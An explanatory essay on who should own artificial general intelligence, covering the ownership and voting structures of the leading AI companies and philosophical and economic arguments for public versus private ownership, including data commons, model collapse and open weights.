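# Who should own AGI, and what its builders owe the public

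## What it means to own AGI, and who owns the companies building it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The word "general" distinguishes it from software that does one thing well, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. The best-known companies trying to build it are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now owned by his rocket company, SpaceX.

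If a company succeeds in building AGI, its owners will own a system that could do much of the paid work in the economy, and people disagree about whether any private owner should. Some want the state or another public body to own AGI. Others would leave it with private companies, either on ordinary terms or on condition that the companies share what they earn. Some of the founders who decide what to build and when to release it also have a personal stake in the dispute, because they own shares worth billions of dollars.

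There is no agreed test for when a system counts as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out intellectual work that nobody pays for. A lot of money has depended on the definition. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and holds a licence to its technology. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Microsoft could have lost that access under the original contract once OpenAI declared it had reached AGI. The two companies rewrote the clause in October 2025. An independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI's board, now decides whether AGI has been reached, and Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and covers models built after AGI.

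### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Nobody can own AI in the broadest sense. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Furendal (2024) points out that machine learning is a set of mathematical and statistical methods, which are too fundamental for even intellectual property law to cover. But people can own what they build with those methods, and he gives OpenAI's model GPT-4 as an example. In practice, a trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer usually keeps this file secret and sells access to the results. Because the company owns the file and shareholders own the company, who would own AGI depends, for now, on who owns the firm that trains it.

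That firm will probably be private, mainly because of cost. Universities developed most of the notable AI models until the mid-2010s. Furendal cites figures showing that in 2023 industry released 108 models and academia 28. Google's first Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on, cost around $900 to train, and the company's flagship model of 2023 cost an estimated $190 million. Anthropic has since committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies raise money on this scale by selling stakes in themselves, which need not give buyers a say in how the company is run.

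Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, and four of them matter most for AGI. Control rights let an owner decide what the company trains, releases, sells or shuts down. Income rights entitle an owner to the profits, or to the gain when the company rises in value. The right of exclusion lets an owner keep other people from using the property. A developer gives up most of this right by publishing a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can run and modify the model. The right of transfer lets an owner sell the property or give it away.

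None of these rights is absolute. Furendal notes that tax law already gives the state part of the profit from private property, and that safety law limits what an owner may do with it. He adds that when thousands of people each own a small share of a company, the managers they employ hold most of the control in practice. A government can also use its regulatory power to direct a company in which it has no shares. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026 to comply with an American export control directive.

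The rights in the bundle can belong to different people. A government could hold non-voting shares, for example. Avcioglu, relaying a Financial Times report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give the US government 5% of the company, worth roughly $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. Suppose a separate fund held the shares, with the votes capped or suspended, as *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends. Taxpayers would gain if OpenAI prospered, but the shares would give the government little or no say over whether OpenAI released a particular model. To stop a release, the government would need a law or a regulator, as it does today.

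OpenAI shows the reverse case, in which an owner chooses the directors without holding most of the income rights. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held about 26% of the operating company and Microsoft held about 27%. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) stresses that only the Foundation appoints the board. The Foundation's holding was still worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

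Selling a share can also change the rights attached to it. Anthropic has issued non-voting stock, called Class N, mainly to its business partners. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

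### What "giving AGI to the public" can mean

People who say AGI should belong to the public may mean any of three things, and a policy that achieves one can easily fail to achieve the others.

Public control means that a government, or another body that answers to citizens, decides what gets trained, released or shut down. Nationalisation is the most direct route, and Furendal calls it the most radical of the options he surveys. State ownership gives the public control only if citizens control the state. Where they do not, Furendal warns, a small political elite can abuse what is nominally collective property.

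Public income means that citizens receive part of the profits or the rise in value, usually through a public wealth fund. This is a publicly held investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. Kalash describes uses for such a fund ranging from computing facilities and worker retraining to direct payments. The model for the payments is Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend, which pays eligible residents a share of investment returns linked to the state's natural resources.

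Public access means people can use the technology, free or at a price they can afford. Kalash treats this as a return separate from any shareholding, and suggests that companies which benefit from public support could repay it with cheap computing credits for universities and start-ups or with AI tools for schools and hospitals. A government could also offer its own model at a fixed price, alongside the commercial ones.

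A company that publishes open weights gives the public access, but no dividend and no vote on what it trains next. A wealth fund with 5% of every AI company would pay out income without changing what AI costs to use. A state laboratory working in secret for the armed forces would give the government control of AGI, but citizens would get neither income from it nor access to it. Other arrangements combine these benefits. In one scheme that Furendal discusses, public bodies offer prizes for the AI systems they want, the winning companies recover their investment, and the resulting models are free for all. The public would then steer development and use the results without owning shares.

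Strictly speaking, public ownership means that a state or another body acting for the public holds control rights, income rights or both. It doesn't include access, which any kind of owner can grant. Public benefit is broader still, since it means good done to people at large, whoever owns the thing that does it. A privately owned model that helped to cure a disease would qualify. "Publicly traded" means that anyone may buy a company's shares on a stock exchange, and a person who buys one becomes a private owner.

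### Conflicts of interest and the duties attached to legal forms

The standard account of conflict of interest comes from medicine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993, when doctors and researchers had growing financial ties to industry. A primary interest is what a professional's judgement is supposed to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study. A secondary interest is anything else the professional stands to gain, most obviously money, but also fame or their family's success. A conflict of interest exists in circumstances where a secondary interest could unduly influence a judgement about the primary one.

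Under Thompson's definition, a conflict of interest is a situation that a person can be in without having done anything wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has a conflict even if she rules against the company and never thinks about the shares. The secondary interest is not wrong in itself either, since doctors, for example, have to earn a living. But outsiders cannot see people's motives, so they cannot reliably tell a sound judgement from one influenced by money. Rules about conflicts therefore address circumstances rather than motives.

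The definition covers an AGI company founder who must decide whether to delay a risky product while holding stock that would lose value from a delay. It also covers governments. Kalash warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may become reluctant to investigate it, and argues that no government can credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm barriers between the roles.

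Thompson's scheme is harder to apply to company directors than to doctors. Everybody agrees that a doctor's judgement should serve the patient, but there is less agreement about what a director's judgement should serve. In an ordinary business, owning shares gives a director, if anything, a reason to do the job better, because the other shareholders also want the price to rise. The stake creates a conflict of interest only to the extent that the director also owes something to the public, which depends partly on the organisation's legal form.

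A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend whatever it earns on its stated purpose. It can own shares in a business, as the OpenAI Foundation does, but it cannot distribute profits to the people who run it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware law also requires them to balance the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Shareholders keep their income rights, and the stated purpose can be broad. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation states its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

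Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a director or trustee to act in the interests of those they serve rather than their own. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charitable nonprofit owe it to the organisation and its mission.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary ones.

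### Who owns the companies now

OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to list their shares, and so far only Anthropic has done so. On 18 November 2026 it priced the shares at $83 each, to trade on Nasdaq from the next day (Anthropic, 2026). On 20 November it announced that the sale had closed, at 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Tech Portal, the price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, so investors in the offering bought roughly one share in twelve.

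OpenAI remains private. Altman told Fortune in September that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the expected IPO date had moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors, having cut its target when demand fell short.

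| Company | Main shareholders | Who appoints the board | Founders' voting power | Publicly traded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27%; OpenAI Foundation, about 26%; other investors and employees (October 2025) | OpenAI Foundation | No special founders' shares known | No |
| Anthropic | Amazon, about 14.7%; Google, about 13.7%; founders, investment funds, employees and the public | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; voting shareholders elect the rest | 50.1% through one jointly held share, plus the votes on the founders' ordinary shares | Yes, since November 2026 |
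| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns all of it; Alphabet's holders include index-fund managers and Google's founders | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet | Yes, as Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg and index-fund managers | Shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg has the deciding vote | Zuckerberg holds a majority | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX owns it; Elon Musk is SpaceX's largest shareholder | SpaceX's shareholders elect SpaceX's board | Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes | Yes, as SpaceX, since June 2026 |

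The OpenAI percentages date from the reorganisation of October 2025. OpenAI has raised a great deal of money since, and issuing new shares reduces every existing holder's percentage, so the Foundation and Microsoft may well own less today. The Foundation's power to appoint the board does not depend on the size of its stake.

Anthropic has divided the bundle of ownership rights more finely than any of the others, with five classes of stock. Members of the public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote per share and a claim on the company's income. Amazon and Google hold Class N, which carries the same income rights but no ordinary vote. The percentages in the table are projections from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, made a day before Anthropic enlarged the offering, so the final figures will differ slightly. They also understate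 Amazon's financial interest in the company, because Amazon holds notes that it could convert into stock. Full conversion would raise its stake to about 23.8%, but Amazon chose to keep an ownership cap in place.

The other three classes carry votes but no income. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a jointly owned company. It has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to cast it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Other employees are to receive Class E shares, which vote on a few limited questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' 50.1% decides the election of only the other three directors, and buyers of Class A stock cannot outvote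 either the founders or the trust.

Founder control is common among technology companies, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic in that tradition. In the older, simpler version, Alphabet and Meta each have a class of stock with ten votes a share, which the founders kept when they sold ordinary shares to everyone else. Those shares pay the same as ordinary ones, so Page, Brin and Zuckerberg get income and extra votes from the same stock. Anthropic's founders instead draw their income from Class A stock and most of their voting power from a share that pays nothing. At Google DeepMind, the founders who matter are Google's, because DeepMind's own founders gave up control of the laboratory when they sold it to Google in 2014.

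## The case that AGI belongs to the public

Furendal gives four reasons for bringing AI under collective ownership, in what he describes as the first systematic discussion of the idea. Two concern justice. He argues that AI companies owe compensation for the digital commons, the shared stock of human work on which they trained their models, and that private ownership of AI may undermine the taxes and welfare systems that keep incomes fair. The other two concern democracy. He argues that citizens should have authority over decisions that affect all of them, and that companies that grow rich enough from AI could become too powerful for a democracy to govern. Furendal offers these reasons as building blocks that people can combine, so the others can still hold if one fails. They also support different remedies, most of which would leave the companies with their present owners.

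### Compensation for the digital commons

AI companies trained their models on books, articles, pictures, music, code and forum posts, mostly without asking or paying the people who made them. Without that material, the models would be far less capable.

A licence fee is the obvious remedy for some people whose work is used to train AI. The digital artist Greg Rutkowski uploaded fantasy images with detailed descriptions, which made them especially useful as training data. In 2022 people noticed that image generators often imitated his style. A company could pay him to use his images. Adobe already pays people for short annotated videos of everyday actions, such as opening a door. Licensing of this kind would raise AI companies' costs without changing who owns the companies.

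It works badly for everyone else. One person's data is worth almost nothing on its own. Furendal cites companies that help people sell their data, and most users can earn only $5 to $15 a month this way. Data becomes valuable when a company combines the records of millions of people. The contracts that would govern a sale are also missing or out of date. Programmers have answered one another's questions on the forum Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company that runs it sold AI developers access to those answers, contributors complained, and the company pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made their posts its property. Many of them had accepted the clause long before they could have known that AI developers would use their posts.

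Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons, which belongs to everyone. A company that trains a model on it is then doing roughly what English landowners did when they fenced off village pasture, a process called enclosure. He extends the argument to the algorithms, because the engineers who designed them relied on science from earlier generations. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth made an earlier version of the complaint in the P2P Foundation's *How Generative AI May Undermine and Enclose the Digital Commons*. They argue that developers use public data and public infrastructure but have no process for returning value to the people who supplied them.

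The idea that enclosure creates a debt is more than two centuries old. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the political writer Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. People who cultivated land owned the improvements they made but not the ground itself, so they owed the community a ground rent. Paine wanted to collect it through a tax on inheritances and to pay every person £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. He would have left the land with its owners, because cultivation had greatly increased what it could produce and he wanted to keep that gain while compensating the people who had lost their share of the land.

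The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, the leading modern advocate of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, without conditions), applies similar reasoning to jobs and inventions. People who hold well-paid jobs or invent profitable technologies are using opportunities that they did not create and that nobody distributed fairly. In a passage Furendal quotes, Van Parijs and his co-author Yannick Vanderborght describe the taxes behind a basic income as fees that producers pay for using a collective inheritance for personal benefit. Unlike Paine's rent, which compensates people for a loss, these fees would be due even if nobody had lost anything.

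On either version, owners who pay keep their property. Furendal accepts that this is also true of AI. The argument shows that AI companies should share their gains more widely, and a basic income or a capital grant like Paine's might be enough. Some of the writers he cites go further and want citizens to formally own the data, through cooperatives or trusts. The public would then be a supplier to the AI companies, which would still belong to their shareholders.

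*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same premise but proposes a right of access instead of a payment. The proposed right is based on the public library, which lets people read regardless of income. Patents and copyrights expire, which suggests that knowledge legally belongs to the public in the end. Crowcroft and colleagues argue that AI systems that companies built from public knowledge should not be available only to people who can afford them. Lending a book costs very little, but every answer from an AI system uses electricity and computing time, and somebody would have to pay for them. Crowcroft and colleagues themselves expect providers to ration access through prices and usage limits as demand grows.

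### The universal destination of goods

Catholic teaching has its own account of what owners owe everyone else. On 15 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The Vatican bulletin that announced its publication ten days later, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on capital and labour.

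The anniversary connects the new encyclical with the church's main teaching on property. In *Rerum novarum* (1891), Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists, but he distinguished the right to own a thing from a right to use it however one likes. Later popes developed this limit on use into the principle of the universal destination of goods, which holds that the goods of creation exist for everyone and that private ownership is legitimate as a way of making them serve everyone. In *Centesimus annus* (1991), John Paul II extended the teaching beyond land and factories when he described know-how, technology and skill as a form of ownership no less important than land. In *Fratelli tutti* (2020), Pope Francis called private property a secondary right that derives from the universal destination of goods.

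Applied to AGI, this doctrine would let a private company own the model, provided it used the model to serve people who hold no shares in the company, including those too poor to be customers. People's claim to benefit doesn't depend on who wrote the training data, so a farmer who has never been online has as strong a claim as the most prolific programmer on Stack Overflow. Taxes, cheap access or a public shareholding could each satisfy the doctrine. It doesn't require common ownership, which Leo XIII rejected as a general rule. People who don't share the religious premise would need another reason to accept the condition.

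### Whether copying takes anything away

An obvious weakness in comparing data to land is that data is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one company's use of it leaves it available to others. Villagers lose their grazing when a landowner fences off a pasture, but a company that copies Wikipedia leaves it intact for rivals to copy. Developers also do a great deal of work to clean and label the data, and they pay people to rate a model's answers so that further training can improve them. On a view that goes back to John Locke, people come to own things through this kind of labour. Furendal combines both objections on the sceptic's behalf by comparing the data to a stream on which a company builds a hydroelectric plant. The company owns the electricity, and the water flows on to anyone who wants to build another plant.

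Paine answered the point about labour by arguing that a farmer who worked the land had a right to the improvements but still owed ground rent. Similarly, the developers' work may entitle them to most of what a model earns, but it doesn't show that they owe nothing for the raw material. How to divide the earnings is a harder question, and the commons argument provides no formula for it.

Non-rivalry is a stronger objection, at least to Paine's version, because his rent compensates people for land they can no longer use. It doesn't defeat Van Parijs's fee, which is a charge for a benefit. But that fee would apply to far more than AI, since every business uses language, mathematics and science that earlier generations left behind. A general tax on profits would collect it without singling out the companies that train models.

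Furendal replies that the enclosure did cause a loss. The first AI companies found an abundance of good human writing online, and latecomers will never be able to extract its value as easily or cheaply. His first reason is that the leading companies have already used most of it, and the main substitute, text written by AI, may cause "model collapse", in which errors build up as models train on other models' output. His second is that generative AI is damaging the forums, newspapers and websites that produced the data, so people will add less to the commons in future. Furendal was writing in 2024, and research from 2025 and 2026 supports the second reason better than the first.

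High-quality text has become scarce, but it hasn't run out. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites projections that the public stock will be exhausted within a few years, while computing power grows faster than the supply of data. *RePro* (2025) also describes the supply as likely to run out rapidly. Both cite forecasts by Villalobos and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation. If exhaustion was still some years away in mid-2026, Furendal was premature to suggest that companies had already reached the end of the data's potential.

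Developers have meanwhile learned to get more out of the text they hold. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compares two models of 8 billion parameters, both trained from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), with a budget of 40 billion tokens each. One model went through the documents four times. The other went through them once, with added passages of reasoning about the content making up the difference in length. The first model's scores levelled off or rose slowly once it had no fresh text, while the second model's kept rising, particularly on mathematics. *RePro* instead trains a model to rephrase web pages faithfully, which could recover some of the large share of collected text that developers normally throw away.

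Model collapse is real, and developers can largely avoid it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, represent the data for each round of training as a mixture:

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ)D₀ + λₜpₜ

Here D₀ is human data, pₜ is the output of the latest model, and λₜ is the proportion of machine-made data in round t. Models tend to produce too many common patterns and too few rare ones, so each round starts from material that has already lost some variety. If λₜ is always 1, with no human data, collapse is inevitable, and a language model's output eventually narrows to a single outcome. The main remedy in the studies that Xie and Hu review is to keep the human data in the mixture and add new material to it instead of replacing the human data.

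A proof in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a simplified case in which the data follow a normal distribution. When synthetic data fully replaces real data, the minimum expected error at first grows with the square of the number of generations, but keeping even 1% real data changes that result. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a less reassuring proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. The results are compatible because a company can keep its models from degenerating and still find that extra data has stopped helping.

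Old human text may therefore become more valuable as machine-made text spreads, since it keeps later models stable. Furendal adds that if the commons belongs to everyone, machine-made text derived from it arguably does too, so a company could not escape the debt by switching to synthetic data. But the old text still exists, and a latecomer who can get it can use it as well as OpenAI did. Whether the commons could be enclosed cheaply only once therefore depends on what access to that text now costs.

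Access is getting more expensive, and creators and institutions are restricting the use of their work. Tumadóttir and Pearson call this reaction "defensive enclosure" in *From Signals to Infrastructure*. Some open-access publishers, for example, now recommend licences that forbid commercial use and adaptations. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has made paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* describes these deals as uncomfortably close to enclosure, though the fees can be seen more narrowly as a way to recover the cost of heavy automated traffic.

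The supply of new work is also under strain. Pham's *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* reports that people are participating less in StackExchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow), Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub, while machine-made contributions pollute what remains. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues report growing tension between AI developers and the communities whose work they use, partly for financial reasons.

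Copying left the commons intact, but it seems to have raised the price for later developers and weakened people's reasons to keep contributing. This loss is smaller than a villager's loss of pasture. It falls mainly on those developers, volunteer communities and readers, so it better justifies a levy to support Wikipedia and newsrooms than an equal payment to every citizen.

### Institutions that keep distribution fair

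Furendal's second rationale concerns how automation may affect the welfare state in the future. Governments pay for healthcare, schools and unemployment benefits largely by taxing wages. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, and governments collect no income tax from unemployed workers or the machines that replace them. Governments could face more claims for support just as their main source of revenue shrinks.

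Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, turns the worry into a "power shift" index, which measures the fraction of all income that goes to AGI labour and AGI capital. In his first model, output Q depends on human labour L, human-owned capital K and their AGI equivalents:

Q = A · L^α · L_AGI^β · K^γ · K_AGI^δ

A is a constant for productivity. Each input earns income in proportion to its exponent, so the index is (β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ). The index therefore depends entirely on exponents that the economist has to assume. If they stay fixed, adding AGI raises both output and human wages, and AGI's share doesn't change. Workers' share falls only if the technology itself changes the exponents in AGI's favour. Stiefenhofer also tries a model in which production needs its inputs in fixed proportions. In that model, people keep their economic power as long as their labour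 is the scarcest input, and lose it once AGI can fully replace them. The equations describe what would have to happen for AGI to impoverish workers, but not how likely that is.

If it did happen, a government could tax capital, land or AI profits instead of wages. Furendal considers this promising and possibly feasible, so his second rationale doesn't strictly require public ownership either. He recommends ownership as a complement to taxes because many people regard their pre-tax income as rightfully theirs and resent redistribution as a kind of confiscation. If AI companies instead had to hand over part of their profits as shares in a citizens' fund, people who received money from the fund would be part-owners collecting a dividend, and their claim to ownership would rest on the digital commons.

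A law that makes a company issue new shares to a fund takes value from the other shareholders much as a tax does, so they might not see a difference between the two. But shares have a practical advantage over a profits tax, because the fund gains when the company's value rises, even in years when the company reports no profit.

### Democratic authority over AI decisions

The third rationale is about who has the right to decide, regardless of who gets the money. A few boards and executives now make the main choices about which AI systems to build and how people will encounter them. Furendal argues that good intentions don't give them the authority to make these choices. Even if a board wanted what the public wanted, the public would not have authorised it to decide and would have no direct way to hold it to account. He draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1985 that whatever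 justifies democracy in the state must also justify it in businesses.

Dahl's argument applies to every large company, so it makes a special case for AGI only if AGI affects people more deeply than other products do, or is harder to avoid. A customer can leave a bad bank more easily than a citizen can leave a bad government, but AGI would be much harder to opt out of if employers, schools and public offices all relied on it. Citizens already have indirect influence because they elect the politicians who pass laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Furendal cautiously concludes that democratising AI "might very well require" a change in private ownership.

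This rationale supports a claim to control rights, which a fund with non-voting shares would not meet. Furendal suggests giving civil-society groups or citizens' funds seats on company boards, as well as setting up state-run AI enterprises. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes changes companies could make themselves, such as giving users and employees a say in decisions and creating outside bodies to protect the company's values. A company that adopts such a scheme voluntarily can usually drop it later, unless the scheme is written into law or into a charter that the company cannot change alone.

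### Protection of democracy from concentrated wealth

Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when AI threatens to concentrate economic and political power in a few companies. Companies can use that power openly by lobbying for weaker rules, but they can also influence governments without lobbying. If a company can move its investment to another country, governments hesitate to tax it, and politicians in poor regions offer tax breaks to whoever promises jobs. A company that owned AGI could have this kind of influence over every government that depended on its services. The public may also be slow to notice such power. Railways and telephone networks first expanded rapidly with subsidies, and according to writing from Loyola University Chicago, people often recognised only afterwards that an essential utility had come under private control.

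Redistribution doesn't solve this problem, because a company that pays generous dividends to citizens can still pressure their government. Furendal thinks regulation may not solve it either, because companies that grow powerful enough could weaken the regulations. He therefore believes the remedy has to change who owns the companies. Public owners would take part in the decisions that give the companies their power, and would consider aims other than profit when making them.

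One problem with his argument is that a company strong enough to defeat regulation could presumably defeat nationalisation too, and would fight harder against it. Public ownership could help only if governments acquired it early, while they were still strong enough to insist, and at that stage they could also impose strong regulation. One possible answer is that shares and board seats last longer than rules, because a later government can repeal a regulation quietly but would have to sell a shareholding in public view. Competition law is another option. Breaking up a dominant company disperses its power without giving any of it to the state, but this would do little if a single model were far ahead of the others.

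Unlike the first two rationales, the fourth therefore gives a reason to change who holds control. But it depends on the prediction that a company will acquire the power Furendal fears, which may not happen if several companies end up with similar models and compete on price. It also assumes that public owners would use that power better, which needs separate evidence about governments.

### Which public has the claim

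People who say that AGI belongs to the public usually mean that a national government should own it. Furendal points out that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might empower Americans but would leave most of the world's population with no influence over them. Most people would also get no share of the income. Altman proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to the US government, but only about one person in 24 lives in the United States.

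Who can claim a share of AGI depends on why the public is owed one. If AI companies owe a debt to the people who wrote the training data, they owe it to contributors in every country, many of whom are dead. They would also owe more to prolific writers in rich countries than to people who have never been online, which most supporters of a public dividend don't want. Furendal avoids this result by basing the right to compensation on common ownership of the digital commons instead of authorship. Everyone then has a share, whether or not they wrote anything, but the compensation is owed to humanity, so no single state can claim it for its own citizens. Crowcroft and colleagues also include future generations, who can't vote in any country today.

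The rationales about fair distribution and democracy fit national governments better, because each country has its own welfare state to protect and its own elections. But a government in Kenya or Brazil can't order an American company to issue shares to its citizens just because AI has cut its tax revenue. It can tax the company's local sales and regulate its local operations, though a small country that bargains alone may achieve little even with those powers. No international body has the power to collect a share of AI profits and distribute it worldwide. A national fund could pay part of its income abroad, but the country's voters would probably resist.

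Some advocates want communities, rather than states, to own AGI. *AI as commons* argues that AI tools and infrastructure must belong to communities. It cites the GovAI Coalition, in which hundreds of American government bodies jointly set standards for buying open-source AI, as a model for collective institutions. Smaller groups may be better at governing what they own, but they leave more people out. Furendal notes that worker cooperatives could serve the industry's employees while doing nothing for people whose jobs AI had replaced.

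### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the closest a company can come to giving AGI away. A programmer in Nairobi can download the file on the same day as one in San Francisco, and governments don't have to agree on how to divide it. Publication also reduces the owner's power over everyone else, because users can keep running their copies if the developer raises its prices or closes, and rival businesses can build on the model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe openness as a long-standing counterweight to concentrated control in computing, with the operating system Linux as an early example. Open communities, often using publicly funded supercomputers, have built some image and audio models that matched or beat similar closed models at release.

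Tan and colleagues nevertheless argue that open source alone won't give most people access to AI. The weights of a large model do nothing until someone runs them on expensive computers, and engineers have to maintain the resulting service. Companies that host closed models also learn from how millions of people use them, while records of how people use an open model are scattered among everyone who runs a copy. Tan and colleagues compare this to an enormous library where the public owns every book but can't find anything without hiring a private guide. Some licences also restrict what users may do or allow the company to withdraw permission, and a company that publishes one model can keep the next one secret.

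Open weights don't satisfy all of Furendal's rationales either. They are available across national borders and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. But if anyone can run the model, competition pushes down the price, and the company has less profit to share with the people whose work went into the model. Open weights therefore benefit users but may not help people who need cash after losing their jobs to automation.

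The objection that open models can be misused is more serious, because a developer can't recall weights after publishing them. A company that hosts its own model can watch for dangerous requests and suspend the users who make them. Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable on government orders, but nobody could have switched off copies already on thousands of computers. Someone with a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Tan and colleagues, who favour openness, acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because safety testing needs steady funding that volunteers can't provide.

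How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A program that summarises documents endangers few people, but AGI could do much of the work of planning a cyberattack or designing a weapon. Defenders of open weights can reply that the same model would help people find and repair weaknesses, and that leaving such a system to a handful of companies is dangerous too. The first argument is stronger for software, where a repair can reach every user within days, than for biological weapons, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

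Open weights also conflict with the demand for public control. Once the weights are released, neither the public nor the company can stop a harmful use. A government that wanted both wide access and a way to stop misuse would have to keep the weights secret and run the model for people, or pay someone else to run it. Tan and colleagues also want public bodies to fund and host AI services, but with open models. Either way, taxpayers would have to pay for the computing.

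## The case for private ownership

Companies that build AGI can argue that they made it and paid for it fairly, so it belongs to them even if other people could make good use of it. They can also argue that everyone is better off when private investors fund AGI and companies compete to build it. The two arguments are independent, so someone who thinks that nobody deserves a $20 billion stake may still believe that private companies' mistakes cost less than governments'.

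### Locke on labour

The English philosopher John Locke made the classic argument from fairness in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that God had given to everyone, and answered that people own themselves and their labour. A man who gathers acorns in a wood has added his labour to them, so they become his. He doesn't need the consent of the rest of humanity, because he would starve waiting for it. But he must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and he must not take more than he can use before it spoils.

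AI companies seem to meet the first condition more easily than Locke's farmers, since copying a web page leaves the original in place. Locke also thought people who improve common resources benefit everyone else. He estimated that ten cultivated acres produce as much as a hundred wild ones, so a farmer who lives off ten acres in effect gives ninety back to mankind. A company that turned old forum posts into a system for diagnosing diseases could make a similar argument. It could also claim its engineers' work, because Locke held that the turf a servant cuts belongs to the servant's master.

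Other passages in Locke support the opposite side. He lists the people whose labour goes into a loaf of bread, including those who trained the oxen and felled the timber for the plough. A similar list for a language model would include everyone who wrote its training data. A baker can answer that he paid for his flour, but AI companies mostly haven't paid for their data. Locke also distinguishes wild land from an English parish common, which villagers held by agreement and nobody could enclose without their consent. Wikipedia's contributors publish under a licence with conditions, so their work is closer to the parish common than to wild land. Locke's theory gives developers a good claim to what they added and a weaker claim to the whole model.

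### Nozick on acquisition and transfer

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick questioned the idea that labour earns ownership. He asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste the juice. He also asked why someone whose labour adds value to a thing should own all of it rather than just the added value. Nozick thought nobody had found a workable way to separate the added value from the rest of the thing. He concentrated instead on whether anyone else loses when a person takes ownership of something.

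On Nozick's theory, people are entitled to whatever they acquired without wronging anyone, or received from someone who was entitled to it. The result can be very unequal and still be just. His rule for acquisition, a milder version of Locke's, is that nobody may permanently own a thing if people who once used it freely end up worse off, unless the owner compensates them. People can't complain that they missed the chance to claim the thing themselves, or that a new competitor took their customers.

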